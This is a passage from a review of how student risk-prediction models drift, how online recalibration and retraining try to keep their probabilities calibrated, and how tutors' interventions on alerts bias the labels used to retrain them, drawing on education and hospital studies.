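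They replayed 108,002 hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020 to predict diagnoses of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. On their calibration index, where 0 is perfect, the unchanged model scored 1.53. The first version reduced this to 0.69 and the second to 0.45, but the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks admissions by risk, hardly moved from 0.904. Refitting a tree-based model every 270 admissions raised the AUC to 0.924, with an index of 0.66. Using the first version to combine the original and refitted models kept the AUC at 0.924 and lowered the index to 0.43.

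Feng and colleagues also proved that, averaged over the whole period, the updates can raise the log loss above that of the unchanged model by only a small amount, which shrinks as outcomes accumulate. This limit shrinks towards zero for the first version, but for the second it includes a term that does not, because that version has to stay ready for change. The proof makes no assumption about how the data arise.

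Gupta and Ramdas later gave an explicit bound for online Platt scaling. If the model's probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, the total log loss after *T* outcomes exceeds that of the best fixed correction, chosen with hindsight, by at most 22B ln(BT). The comparison includes only corrections with a² + b² ≤ B². For *B* = 2 and the 1,200 outcomes that 100 students produce in 12 weeks, the bound allows an excess of 0.29 per prediction. Predicting 50% every time gives a log loss of only 0.69 per prediction, so the guarantee is almost useless for a single course. After 200,000 outcomes, the allowed excess falls to 0.003 per prediction. The actual excess may be far smaller than these limits.

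Under label shift, an online correction can also work without outcome labels. In *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, Jeong, An and colleagues (2026) study a method that uses a separate, calibrated classifier to estimate the new outcome rate from unlabelled data, then adapts the original model to that rate.

### What anyone can guarantee about arbitrary data

A method that does nearly as well as the best Platt correction may still be poorly calibrated, because even the best one may fit badly. Some algorithms can guarantee calibration for any sequence of outcomes, generally by choosing some of their predictions at random, but those that ignore the features predict roughly the average outcome so far for every student.

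The guarantees are also weaker when the data may change arbitrarily. *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) analyses forecasts that use only past outcomes. If the risk never changes, the average calibration error over *T* outcomes can shrink in proportion to 1/√*T*. For arbitrary sequences, the best practical algorithms achieve about 1/∛*T*. The paper's method achieves roughly √(*W*/*T*) when the risk is constant within each of *W* stretches, and it doesn't require the times of the changes as input. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 10,000 outcomes give an error of 0.01 for a constant risk, 0.02 for four stretches and 0.05 for arbitrary data.

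Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, presented an algorithm that improves calibration with little loss of predictive quality. It receives each probability from the original model and outputs a corrected one before the outcome is known. They proved that it can bring the expected calibration error down to ε while raising the Brier score by at most ε², after a number of outcomes proportional to 1/ε³. No algorithm can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. Halving the calibration error therefore takes eight times as many outcomes, compared with sixteen times as many for the earlier method of Okoroafor, Sun and Kleinberg in *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability*.

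For an error of 0.05, 1/ε³ is 8,000, which is nearly seven terms of weekly outcomes from a class of 100. The theorem still holds if earlier predictions affect later outcomes, but not if a prediction affects its own outcome, as happens when an alert prompts a tutor to call the student.

Hu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a neural network that distinguishes photographs of cats and dogs. They replayed 2,000 test photographs 100 times in random order, making a stream of 200,000. From the halfway point, they flipped each label with a probability of 0.2. The photographs stayed the same, so this was pure concept drift. A monotone correction can repair it because a true probability *p* becomes 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which keeps the photographs in the same order.

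They also tested "calibeating", a method designed to match the score of a forecaster who knows in advance how often the outcome follows each of the model's probabilities. The table gives results for the whole stream.

| Method | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.154 | about 82% |
| Calibeating | 0.058 | – |
| Recalibration | 0.012 | 78.6% |
| Calibeating, then recalibration | 0.013 | 82.4% |

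The original network was 89.6% accurate on unflipped labels, which implies an accuracy of about 74% after the change. Recalibration removed more than 90% of the calibration error and slightly improved the Brier score, but it lowered accuracy, which the theorem does not guarantee, by about 3 points. Calibeating lowered the Brier score by roughly the original network's mean squared calibration error, which must be at least 0.154², or 0.024. Using both methods together kept nearly all of the improvement in calibration without the loss of accuracy.

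### Right on average, wrong this week

The results cover both halves of the stream together, so a low calibration error does not show how quickly the algorithm adapted to the flipped labels. If the true probability of a dog was 95% before the change, it was 77% afterwards. A forecaster who predicted 86% throughout would have been calibrated over the whole stream but wrong by 9 points in each half.

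The same can happen from week to week in a course. If a model predicts 30% every week, but the risk is 20% in ordinary weeks and 40% in an equal number of exam weeks, the model is right on average but wrong every week. Correcting it with last week's outcomes increases the error whenever the type of week changes. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found such reversals in models that predict online clicks. After one training period, all three models predicted too few clicks on Sunday and Monday but too many on Wednesday. A correction fitted on Sunday and Monday would have raised Wednesday's predictions even further. Recalibrating on recent data usually helped when a model was miscalibrated, but it sometimes did harm.

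Errors for different groups of students can cancel out in the same way. Feng and colleagues simulated two groups of patients, one with 20% of the cases and the other with 80%, whose risks changed differently. With the second version of their method, a single correction lowered the overall calibration index from 0.91 to 0.30. But the index was 0.59 in the small group and 0.18 in the large one, because most of the outcomes that shaped the correction came from the large group. A correction with separate terms for each group lowered the index to 0.50 in the small group but raised it to 0.23 in the large one. Their guarantee applies to a group only if that group has a separate correction.

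Calibration within groups is also harder in theory. In *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, Collina, Lu and colleagues proved that, for arbitrary data, the calibration error must shrink more slowly than for overall calibration, even with three groups. In practice, the obstacle is again noise in small groups. An intercept shift fitted to 15 part-time students with a true risk of 20% has a standard error of 0.65, so the corrected odds could easily be half or twice what they should be.

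## Does updating keep student prediction models reliable in practice?

Updating may keep student prediction models reliable, but the closest studies cannot show that it does. Those that update a model every week don't compare it with a fixed model, and those that compare old and refitted models across years measure classification rather than calibration. Yearly retraining brought slight gains in one deployed service. In other cases where a model seemed to lose accuracy in a new year, its first test had probably overestimated its accuracy.

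### Two years of updates on Moodle logs

Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl come closest to testing a live service. They replayed their logs in calendar order, developed their models on predictions made up to February 2016, and used the next 14 months to fit a Platt correction. They then tested the models on 49,329 predictions made between April 2017 and May 2019. The models kept learning throughout, but the Platt correction stayed fixed.

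One study compared a logistic regression with two kinds of neural network. The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.755. An online sequential extreme learning machine, which has a fixed random hidden layer and updates only its output weights, had an AUC of 0.766. An echo state network, which works similarly but also keeps a running summary of each student's earlier weeks, had an AUC of 0.774.

Weekly results varied widely in Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl's study, which used average precision, a ranking measure that for random guessing roughly equals the share of cases in which the predicted outcome occurs. The three models' weekly averages were between 0.73 and 0.75, but in the week of 2 April 2018 all three fell to between 0.36 and 0.41. Because they fell together, the cause was more likely unusual behaviour or an unusual rate of inactivity that week than a bad update.

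The researchers found no lasting decline, but they could have missed a slow one. The fitted trends sloped downwards by 0.06 to 0.09 over the 108 weeks. Chance could easily produce such a slope when the weekly scores have a standard deviation of about 0.13, but so could a real decline.

The study also cannot show how much updating helped. It includes simple reference scores, such as the running rate of inactivity in each course, but no copy of a model left unchanged after April 2017. Steady performance could mean that the updates corrected for drift or that there was little drift to correct.

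The two neural networks may also have changed very little during the test, so frozen copies might have made much the same predictions. Both networks learn by recursive least squares, and the paper specifies no forgetting factor, so old outcomes keep their full weight. By April 2017 the models had about 115,000 outcomes to learn from, and an average week of the test added about 760, or less than 1%.

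The researchers did test whether updating the alert threshold worked better than keeping it fixed. For each model, they set the fixed threshold to the value that gave the highest correlation between alerts and outcomes before April 2017, and they chose a new rolling threshold after each batch of outcomes. The rolling threshold lowered the correlation from 0.396 to 0.387 for the logistic regression and left it unchanged at 0.405 and 0.423 for the other two models. On average, the rolling thresholds were within half a percentage point of the fixed ones, so the fixed thresholds needed little correction. This result applies only to the choice of threshold for models that were already being updated.

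### Were the probabilities right?

Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl report that the Platt correction lowered the Brier score from 0.194–0.200 to 0.182–0.188. They do not say whether these figures come from the test period or from the earlier data used to fit the correction. They give no reliability diagram, calibration slope or expected calibration error.

The threshold results do allow a rough check. A threshold of 30% on the echo state network's corrected probabilities flagged 49.8% of the test predictions and caught 75.0% of the inactive cases. A threshold of 40% flagged 36.3% and caught 62.5%. So 13.5% of predictions had probabilities between 30% and 40%, and these contained 12.5% of the inactive cases. Inactivity followed 37.7% of all predictions, so its rate in this band was 0.125 × 0.377 / 0.135, or about 35%.

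The same calculation gives the other rates in the table. The middle columns meet at each model's frozen threshold.

| Model | Below 30% | 30% to frozen threshold | Frozen threshold to 50% | 50% or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (threshold 45%) | 20% | 35% | 50% | 68% |
| Extreme learning machine (threshold 35%) | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Echo state network (threshold 40%) | 19% | 35% | 47% | 71% |

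Each observed rate lies within its band, although the logistic regression's 50% is at the very top of a band that starts at 45%. The probabilities were therefore roughly right over the two years as a whole, even though the inactivity rate had risen from 33.4% in the calibration period to 37.7%. If that rise had been a pure label shift and the models had not adapted, a predicted 35% would have meant a true risk of about 39%. The updates may have corrected for the rise, or the students' features may already have reflected it.

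The bands are too wide to reveal errors of a few percentage points. They also combine 65 weeks of predictions, so errors in different weeks could cancel out.

### Yearly retraining at Pythia

Staff at Siberian Federal University use Pythia's predictions, so its record is evidence from a real deployment. Kustitskaya and colleagues studied two kinds of model that predict whether a student will fail at least one course in the current semester. One uses a student's profile, including earlier grades, age and field of study. The other uses clicks and grades from the course site, together with the profile model's prediction.

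The original profile model was trained on 115,635 records of 38,550 students from 2018 to 2021. Its performance declined slightly from 2022 to 2024. The researchers tried retraining it on all earlier years and on the previous year alone. Both methods improved its performance slightly for spring 2023 and autumn 2024. The researchers chose the previous year alone because the oldest data might add noise.

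The performance of the log-based models fell far more. The researchers trained one for autumn and one for spring on data from 2022. In cross-validation, the autumn model had a recall of 0.991, meaning it identified 99.1% of the students who went on to fail a course. Its recall was 0.58 in autumn 2023 and 0.689 in autumn 2024. The spring model's recall fell from 0.993 to 0.741 after one year.

Kustitskaya and colleagues concluded that the models had overfitted. The later results support this, since the autumn model did better after two years than after one, whereas steadily accumulating drift should have made it worse. Cross-validation may also have overstated the models' performance. The models make a prediction for each student every week, and each student's outcome is the same all semester. If the random folds put different weeks from the same student into the training and test data, a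 model could score well by matching students to outcomes already in its training data.

Changes in the inputs were a poor predictor of these losses. Between autumn 2022 and autumn 2023, recall fell sharply even though every feature had a population stability index below 0.1, a shift the researchers treat as negligible. A university that monitored only the individual features would have had no warning. By autumn 2024, half of the features had shifted moderately or substantially, but recall was higher than the year before.

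The researchers refitted the log-based models only on data from 2022, so the study does not test whether newer data would have repaired them. They tried limiting the models' complexity more strongly, removing unstable features, and doing both. Only the combination, which left nine features in each model, helped, and only slightly. They had used errors from 2023 to decide which features to remove, so the results for autumn 2024 are the fairer test.

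### Finding the features that stopped helping

Kustitskaya and colleagues chose those features using a method called SHAP loss. SHAP normally divides a model's prediction among its features by estimating how much each one changes the prediction, averaged over different combinations of the others. SHAP loss divides the model's error in the same way. A negative value means that a feature reduced the error for a student, and a positive value means that it increased the error.

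The monitoring works as follows:

1. After the exams, the software calculates every feature's SHAP loss for the training data and for the new semester.
2. It compares the two averages for each feature, separately for each week of the semester.
3. It reports drift if the difference is statistically significant and also large enough to matter. The size of the difference is measured in standard deviations, because trivial differences become significant in large samples.

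One input to the spring model is the average of a separate model's forecasts for the student's courses. In week 14, this input reduced the model's error in the 2022 training data but slightly increased it in 2023. Its average SHAP loss, which measures its contribution to the error, rose from −0.05 to 0.01, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. In the autumn model, 28 of 35 inputs shifted by at least 0.2 standard deviations in at least one week, as did 25 of 33 in the spring model. The profile model's prediction was among the most stable inputs to both.

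This can direct staff to a specific problem, such as a change in how the software encodes a category, which the overall error might hide. But overfitting can produce the same pattern as drift. An overfitted model's features look more helpful in the training data than they really are, so they will seem to get worse in any new data, even if students have not changed. Comparing two later years with each other would avoid this.

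SHAP loss also requires exam results, so Pythia can use it only twice a year. During a semester, the software can calculate how features contribute to predictions, but not how they contribute to errors. The researchers have found no clear relation between shifts in these two kinds of contribution.

Some of the instability came from how Pythia scales its features. It scales some by the group's average and spread, and others by the group's lowest and highest values. Between 2022 and 2024, none of the features scaled by the average had a stability index of 0.1 or more, but all six scaled by the lowest and highest values did. One exceptionally active student can raise the highest value and so change those six features for everyone else in the group.

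### First-year students without a record

Retraining cannot supply missing data. Earlier university grades are among the profile model's most important inputs, but new students have none in autumn. The model's F-score, which combines recall with the share of flagged students who fail, was 20% lower for first-year students than for others in autumn 2022, 18% lower in autumn 2023 and 16% lower in autumn 2024. The gap disappeared each spring, once the students had first-semester grades.

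Kustitskaya and colleagues suggest filling the gap with admission data and entrance exam results. Until that gap is filled, first-year students at risk are more likely to miss timely support. The F-score does not measure whether the probabilities predicted for these students are wrong, since a model can be calibrated without separating students well.

### Last year's model and this year's class

In *Learning Analytics for Early Identification of At-Risk Students and Feedback Intervention*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gap between an old model and a refitted one. They trained random forests on 1,003 students who took a programming course at an Australian university in 2022. In weeks 5 and 8 of the 2023 course, which had 1,599 students, they used these models to choose which students to email. Once the 2023 grades were known, they trained and tested models within the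 2023 class.

The table gives the results. The last two columns refer to the first prediction, which used data up to week 4.

| Training class | Test class | AUC, data to week 4 | AUC, data to week 7 | Failing students flagged | Flagged students who failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2022 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 92% | 94% |
| 2022 | 2023 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 35% | 42% |
| 2023 | 2023 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 88% | 92% |

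The AUC on the new class is above 0.8 in the abstract, but 0.72 and 0.78 in the detailed results. Dai and colleagues recommend regular updates with data from new cohorts. Their results appear to support this strongly, since training on the 2023 class raised the AUC by 0.24 at the first prediction.

But no university could have obtained that gain during the 2023 course, because refitting the model required the final grades of the students it was trained on. The test also doesn't show how well a model trained on 2023 data would have worked in 2024, which is how a university that retrains yearly would use it.

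The comparison itself is probably not like for like. If a share *f* of students fail, the share that a model classifies wrongly is

f(1 − r) + f r (1 − p) / p,

where *r* is the share of failing students it flags and *p* is the share of flagged students who fail. The old model classified 18% of the 2023 students wrongly, which implies that about 16% of them failed. The refitted model classified 9% wrongly, which implies that about 46% failed. Both figures are supposed to describe the same class.

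The most likely explanation is that the researchers balanced the classes when they tested a model within one year. Balancing alone does not change the AUC, but if they duplicated the records of failing students, or generated synthetic ones from them, before splitting the data into folds, copies or near-copies of the same student would appear in both the training and test data. That would inflate the AUCs of 0.96 and 0.98, and the true benefit of the newer data could be far smaller than 0.24.

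Changes in record-keeping may also have contributed to the old model's poor results. In 2022, 332 students were beyond their first year, but at most 67 had any earlier grade on record. In 2023, 192 students had at least one earlier fail on record, compared with four in 2022. This jump looks more like incomplete data in 2022 than a change in the students. However, the ten most important features in each model all described online activity, so missing grades can explain only part of the drop in performance.

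### Learning from the current class before the exam

Dai and colleagues suggest updating a model during the term with scores from a mid-semester test or assignment in place of final results. Hlosta and colleagues had already done something similar in 2017 with their Ouroboros method, which uses submission of the next assignment as the label. They fit a new model for each prediction date, so the training data always include the most recent behaviour. They report that the method compares well with models trained on earlier runs of a course, which suggests that current data can replace missing history.

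The predicted probabilities of submission can be too low, because the labels come from the days before the prediction and many students submit just before a deadline. Suppose 10% of the remaining students submitted in the past four days but 80% will do so in the next four. A model calibrated on the past four days would predict about 10% on average. Even if every student's relative risk stayed the same, the predicted odds of submission would have to be multiplied by 36. The correct factor is unknown until the deadline passes, unless earlier assignments provide an estimate. This error matters less for the intended use, because Hlosta and colleagues rank students so that staff can contact as many as resources allow.

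Labba and Boyer, in *Towards an Online Incremental Approach to Predict Students*, retrained a random forest each week on a replay memory of no more than 80 stored examples. They compared two ways of choosing those examples, using 39 weeks of records from 363 Open University students, 97 of whom failed.

The simpler method was random selection. The other was a genetic algorithm, which started with 20 candidate memories and trained a model on each. It kept the candidates whose models scored best, combined parts of them, made a few random changes, and repeated the process five times. Compared with random selection, this raised accuracy by up to 10% and lowered the log loss by about 0.1. Accuracy also varied less across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1% to 2.1%, depending on the week, compared with 1% to 9% for random selection.

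These results show that the choice of examples matters when the memory is very small, but they do not establish that weekly retraining is worthwhile, because the study had no fixed model for comparison. The labels were the students' final results, which nobody would have known in the first weeks of a live course. The algorithm scored each candidate memory on a small test set. If the reported accuracy comes from the same set, selecting the best of many candidates would have inflated it.

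The memory was also designed to hold equal numbers of passing and failing students, although only 27% of the class failed. This balancing inflates the predicted risk of failing unless the service corrects for it, but Labba and Boyer reported only log loss and did not check calibration.

### Calibration in another course or a later cohort

*Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* examines calibration across courses, but not over successive years. The study covers 389 students in three theoretical computer science courses at two German universities. The researchers counted students as at risk if they failed the exam or came close to failing. At the first university, 56% were at risk in a logic course and 62% in another course. In a logic course at the second university, 14% were at risk.

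Platt scaling worked well when the researchers trained a model on the first logic course and applied it to the other course at the same university. At the second university, the corrected probabilities were still much too high. Under pure label shift, a drop in the base rate from 56% to 14% would reduce a student's risk from 80% to 34%, so a correction fitted at the first university could not be right at the second.

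Adjusting for the new rate would not have been enough, because the data also meant something different at the second university. Students at the first university earned bonus points for completing exercises. At the second, students needed a minimum number of points to sit the exam, and many stopped submitting exercises once they had enough. Predictions transferred between the universities were generally close to random, and recalibration cannot fix that.

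The researchers also fitted a separate model for each week of the semester, using all the data up to that point. Platt scaling calibrated the predictions better in the early weeks than later, and the later errors were most noticeable at the second university. More data about each student therefore did not automatically improve the probabilities. But the study shows calibration only in plots, and only about 21 students at the second university were at risk, so the size of the change is uncertain.

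A fixed model can also remain calibrated for later students. Shaikhanova, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Predictive Modeling for Educational Equity*, predicted failure at the Open University from the first 14 days of a course. They trained their models on 13,910 students, applied Platt scaling, and tested them on 8,527 students from later course runs. The failure rate rose from 28.6% in the training data to 36.1% in the later runs, but they report that the predicted probabilities still matched the observed failure rates.

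That would be surprising if the change had been a pure label shift, which would have turned a predicted 30% into a true risk of about 38%. A covariate shift could explain it, since a model predicts more failures without any update if more students show the early behaviour that the model associates with failing. The best model had an AUC of 0.789 on the later students. This is one dataset from 2013 and 2014, but it shows that a higher failure rate alone is not enough reason to assume that a model needs retraining.

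### The comparison that is missing

The table compares the studies by what they predicted and how they tested it.

| Study | Target | Label delay | Update schedule | Fixed model for comparison | Calibration reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl | Inactivity next week | 7 days | As outcomes arrive | No | Brier score and log loss, period unclear |
| Kustitskaya and colleagues, profile model | Failing at least one course | Until the exams | Yearly | Yes | No |
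| Kustitskaya and colleagues, log-based models | Failing at least one course | Until the exams | Refitted on 2022 data only | Original models | No |
| Dai and colleagues | Failing the course | Until final grades | Refitted after the course | Yes | No |
| Labba and Boyer | Failing the course | Until final results, ignored in the test | Weekly | No | Log loss only |
| Hlosta and colleagues | Submitting the next assignment | Days | New model for each prediction date | Models from earlier course runs | Designed for ranking |
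| *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* | Failing or nearly failing the exam | Until the exam | None | All models fixed | Plots |
| Shaikhanova and colleagues | Failing the course | Until final results | None | All models fixed | Reported to match |

None of these studies compares the calibration of an updated model with that of a fixed one during the same semester. The hospital study by Feng and colleagues made a similar comparison on a single stream of admissions, and recalibration substantially reduced the error. But hospital diagnoses do not follow a teaching calendar, so the size of the reduction may differ for student models.

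Researchers could make the missing comparison with the existing Moodle logs. They could replay the same 49,329 predictions with models frozen in April 2017, with frozen models recalibrated as outcomes arrive, and with the updated models. Calibration curves for each week of term would show whether the updates improved the probabilities and whether recalibration alone would have been enough.

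## What does a retrained model learn when its earlier alerts changed the outcomes?

A retrained model learns how often students fail when someone has already acted on the old model's alerts, which may be much less often than they would fail without help. Suppose a model correctly gives a student a 60% risk of failing, a tutor steps in, and the student passes. The record now pairs the behaviour of a struggling student with a pass. A model trained on many such records will give similar students a lower risk, so tutors may not help them next term.

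This change in the training labels is contamination by intervention. Every label is accurate, unlike in error amplification, where a model's wrong predictions corrupt the labels. Contamination by intervention looks just like concept drift in the records, because the same features now go with a lower risk, but it calls for a different response. Tutors can stop worrying about students with few clicks if those students are safer because they can download the recordings, but should keep phoning them if the "calls" are the only reason they are safer.

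### What the second model estimates

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, describe the problem with a causal model. Before anyone uses a score, a person's features *X* affect the outcome *Y* only in the usual ways, and the first score estimates P(Y|X). Once staff see the score, there is a second route from *X* to *Y*: the features determine the score, the score prompts help, and the help changes the outcome. A second score fitted to the new data therefore estimates

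P(Y | X, do[show the first score]),

where "do" marks something that people make happen, not something they merely observe. When the second score replaces the first, staff no longer see the first score, so the condition under which the estimate was right has gone.

Liley and colleagues compare this to influenza vaccination. A high risk of influenza justifies vaccinating many people, which lowers the risk. Someone who then estimated the risk from the vaccinated population might conclude that nobody needs the vaccine.

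### Scores that settle and scores that alternate

Liley and colleagues also worked out what happens when a service keeps replacing its score in this way. They assumed that:

- each round involves new people from the same population, and analysts train only on the latest round
- the underlying risks, and the way staff respond to a given score, stay the same
- a higher score leads to more help and more help lowers the risk, both smoothly
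- each new score exactly equals the observed risk for people with the same features.

Under these assumptions, a higher old score always produces a lower new one, so exactly one score stays the same after retraining. If staff respond weakly enough to the score, and the risk responds weakly enough to their help, successive scores approach that value, alternating above and below it. If these responses are so strong that a small rise in the old score near that value lowers the new score by at least as much, the scores instead end up alternating between two values.

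Two invented examples show both patterns. In each, a group of students has a 60% risk of failing without support, and each term's failure rate becomes the next term's score. In the first, support cuts the risk in proportion to the score, so the new score is 0.6(1 − 0.8 × old score). In the second, tutors help only if the score is above 0.5, and their help halves the risk.

| Term | Proportional support: score | Failure rate | Support above 0.5: score | Failure rate |
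|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Long run | 0.41 | 0.41 | alternates | alternates |

With proportional support, the gap between the score and its final value of 0.41 roughly halves at each update. With the threshold, students get no help every other term, because the previous term's students got help and did well. The theorem does not cover the threshold case, since the tutors' response jumps at 0.5, but the same kind of alternation occurs.

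Keeping all the old data in the training window doesn't solve the problem. In the threshold example, the score would be the average failure rate so far. It would stay near 0.5, and students would get help in about one term out of three.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that if the response is linear, a university could in theory calculate the unsupported risk from successive scores. In the proportional example, the score first changes by −0.288 and then by +0.138. Dividing the second change by the first gives −0.48, the strength of the feedback. The unsupported risk is then 0.312 + 0.48 × 0.60, or 0.60.

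But with 100 students a term, each failure rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the estimated feedback could be far from −0.48. Hardt also shows that the calculation fails if the underlying risk or the response changes between updates. A university that retrains because of drift should expect such changes.

### Calibrated, but wrong about who needs help

The settled score of 0.41 is calibrated, since 41% of the students fail. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced the term for predictions that affect what they predict, calls such a model performatively stable. The model has the lowest error on the data that its use produces, so retraining does not change it.

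But the students' risk without support is still 60%. If the university had kept the first score, tutors would have given more support and 31% would have failed. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar medical example. A patient has a 50% risk untreated and 10% with full treatment, but a stable score of about 30% leads doctors to treat the patient only mildly.

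The settled scores can also rank students in the wrong order. Suppose a second group has a 50% risk of failing and the support does nothing for them, perhaps because they need money and the tutors offer study advice. Their score stays at 0.50, while the first group's settles at 0.41. Tutors would then give more support to the second group, even though its risk without support is lower and the support doesn't help.

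Contamination also makes a fixed model hard to monitor. Suppose half of a class has a 60% risk of failing without support and the other half has a 20% risk. A model predicts both risks correctly, and its alerts lead to support that halves the risk for the first group. Because the alerts worked, only 30% of that group fails, which makes the model look badly miscalibrated and lowers its AUC from 0.71 to 0.57.

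*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for a model with one yes-or-no feature. If nobody received the treatment before and the model directs it to high-risk patients, a fall in AUC means the model helped, and a rise means it did harm. A model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nothing, so it is useless for deciding whom to treat.

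Recalibration does not avoid the problem either. In the same class, the predictions average 40% but only 25% of students fail. An intercept shift that corrects the average would change the two predictions to 40% and 10%, and neither matches the observed risks of 30% and 20%. The 40% prediction is also well below the risk that the students who most need support would face without it.

### How much accuracy do hospital models lose?

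The best estimates of the size of this effect come from hospitals. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated it with real patient records. In one experiment, a model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care. The researchers split the records into ten periods, trained the model on one, and applied it to the next. They then changed the recorded outcome of 5% of the patients whose deaths it had correctly predicted, as if the alerts had saved them, and retrained it.

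After one retraining, the AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when alerts had no effect. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity (the share of survivors who correctly receive no alert) was 27% instead of 44%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. Performance roughly stabilised after two or three retrainings. In the published version of the study, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

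Averaged over all retrainings, specificity was 60% when alerts had no effect, 48% when they saved 5% of correctly flagged patients, and 41% when they saved 50%. The first drop, of 12 points, is surprisingly large for so few changed labels, and saving ten times as many patients lowered specificity by only 7 more points.

Part of the explanation may be that Vaid and colleagues also simulated neglect, assuming that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly considered safe would die because staff paid them less attention. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without alerts, and the model flags 90 of them. Saving 5% of those 90 prevents four or five deaths. If the model correctly considers 44% of the 900 survivors safe, neglect adds about four deaths, all among patients with low scores. Deaths are much rarer than survivals, so those few can damage the model's ranking of patients more than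 the same number of survivors with high scores.

In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues found smaller losses for CHARTwatch, a model that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since 2020 to warn staff when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed patient charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented the outcome. They then simulated retraining with several rates of prevention, and judged 10% to be the closest to what they had observed. Each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over successive retrainings.

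This is more reassuring than the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, because the rate of prevention came from real alerts. But Colacci and colleagues presented their results on a poster with little detail about the method, and they had to judge what would have happened to each patient without the alert. They report the loss in AUC but not the loss in calibration.

One model's alerts can also distort the labels used to train another model. Vaid and colleagues simulated alerts for kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in its training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When alerts prevented half of the correctly predicted injuries, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data, and the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%. The same could happen with the Open University's two models. If a call about a missing assignment helps a student pass the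 module, it also changes that student's label in the pass model's training data.

### Do alerts change students' outcomes?

Contamination can be large only if alerts change many outcomes, and evidence that they do so in education is weak. The most extensive study is of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time and labelled the student as low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for a high-risk label. These students are nearly alike except for the label, so a difference in their graduation rates is probably due to the label.

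The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). If the true effect is close to zero, the alerts barely changed the outcomes used for retraining. About 17% of students with a moderate-risk label did not graduate on time. If the high-risk label lowered that rate by 5 points, it would prevent more than a quarter of those failures, and a model retrained on the results would underestimate the risk of similar students. The estimate applies only to students near the cutoff and is weak evidence about those at much higher risk.

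The wait for graduation results also delayed any effect of earlier alerts on the training data. Each year, the state trained new models on the five latest cohorts with known graduation results. The 2020–21 model for 8th-grade students used cohorts from 2011–12 to 2015–16, but scores are available only from 2013–14 onwards. Students with scores therefore took years to make up most of the training data. A weekly inactivity model could reach the same point within a month.

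The Wisconsin scores consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, the average score was about 35% for White students and 60% for others. Successful support could cause errors in this direction by keeping students from dropping out, but these errors were far too large for that to be the main cause.

Randomised trials of school warning systems have also found limited effects. In a trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, the schools that adopted a system had slightly less chronic absence after a year. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the trial's other outcomes, including low grades, whereas *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that course failure also fell. Either way, the alerts would contaminate a model that predicts absence.

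Evidence on whether alerts change outcomes at universities is mixed. Alerts had no consistent effect on pass rates at the Open University, while supported students at Massey failed fewer courses in a non-randomised comparison. In the programming course that Dai and colleagues studied, the emails to flagged students may have helped some of them pass. If so, the 2022 model's predictions looked worse than they were, and the model refitted on 2023 data learned from outcomes that the emails had partly changed. No tutor saw the alerts in the Moodle study, so its steady results do not show how well weekly updating would work once tutors responded to the predictions.

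### Hiding some students' scores

The most reliable remedy is a holdout group. The university selects some students at random and shows staff no scores for them, though they still receive the usual support. It then retrains the model only on this group, because the alerts did not affect their outcomes.

Tutors may know things the model doesn't when they choose whom to help, so alerted students who received no help may not represent the whole alerted group. Suppose a model gives 100 students a 60% risk of failing, but their tutors know that half of them have an 80% risk and the other half 40%. The tutors phone the students at 80% and halve their risk, so 40% of each half fail. An analyst who looked only at the students nobody phoned would estimate the whole group's risk without support at 40% instead of 60%.

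A larger holdout group makes the update more accurate but leaves more students without alerts. For a single class, even the simplest update, an intercept shift, would be too noisy. Holding out 10 students with 30% risks from a class of 100 gives the shift a standard error of 0.69. Holding out 500 of a university's 10,000 students reduces the standard error to 0.10, provided that one correction suits all its courses.

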